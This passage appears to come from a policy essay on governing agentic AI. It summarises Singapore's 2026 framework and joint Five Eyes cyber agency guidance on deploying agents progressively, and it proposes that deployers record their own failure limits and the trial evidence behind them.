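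Singapore's digital ministry launched a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and was updated in June. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises the framework's four parts: limits on agents' autonomy and access, human approval at significant checkpoints, technical controls including baseline testing, and responsibility among end users. An organisation could follow the advice on access and the advice on testing without making one depend on the other. At the launch, SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI* reported that guidelines for testing agents were still in preparation.

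The advice most similar to promotion is joint guidance issued on 1 May 2026 by six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that it recommends deploying agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks. That recommendation covers the order in which to widen access but not the evidence needed at each step. The guidance itself, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), says organisations should also consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. The shop might find, for example, that a tracking link in every dispatch email answers most delivery questions without an assistant.

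A regulator would have trouble choosing a single limit for all deployers, since the acceptable rate of harmful failures depends on how serious a failure would be. It could instead require each deployer to record its own limit, the trial in which the assistant met it, and the date the evidence expires. Hsu and colleagues' profile already has a place for all three.
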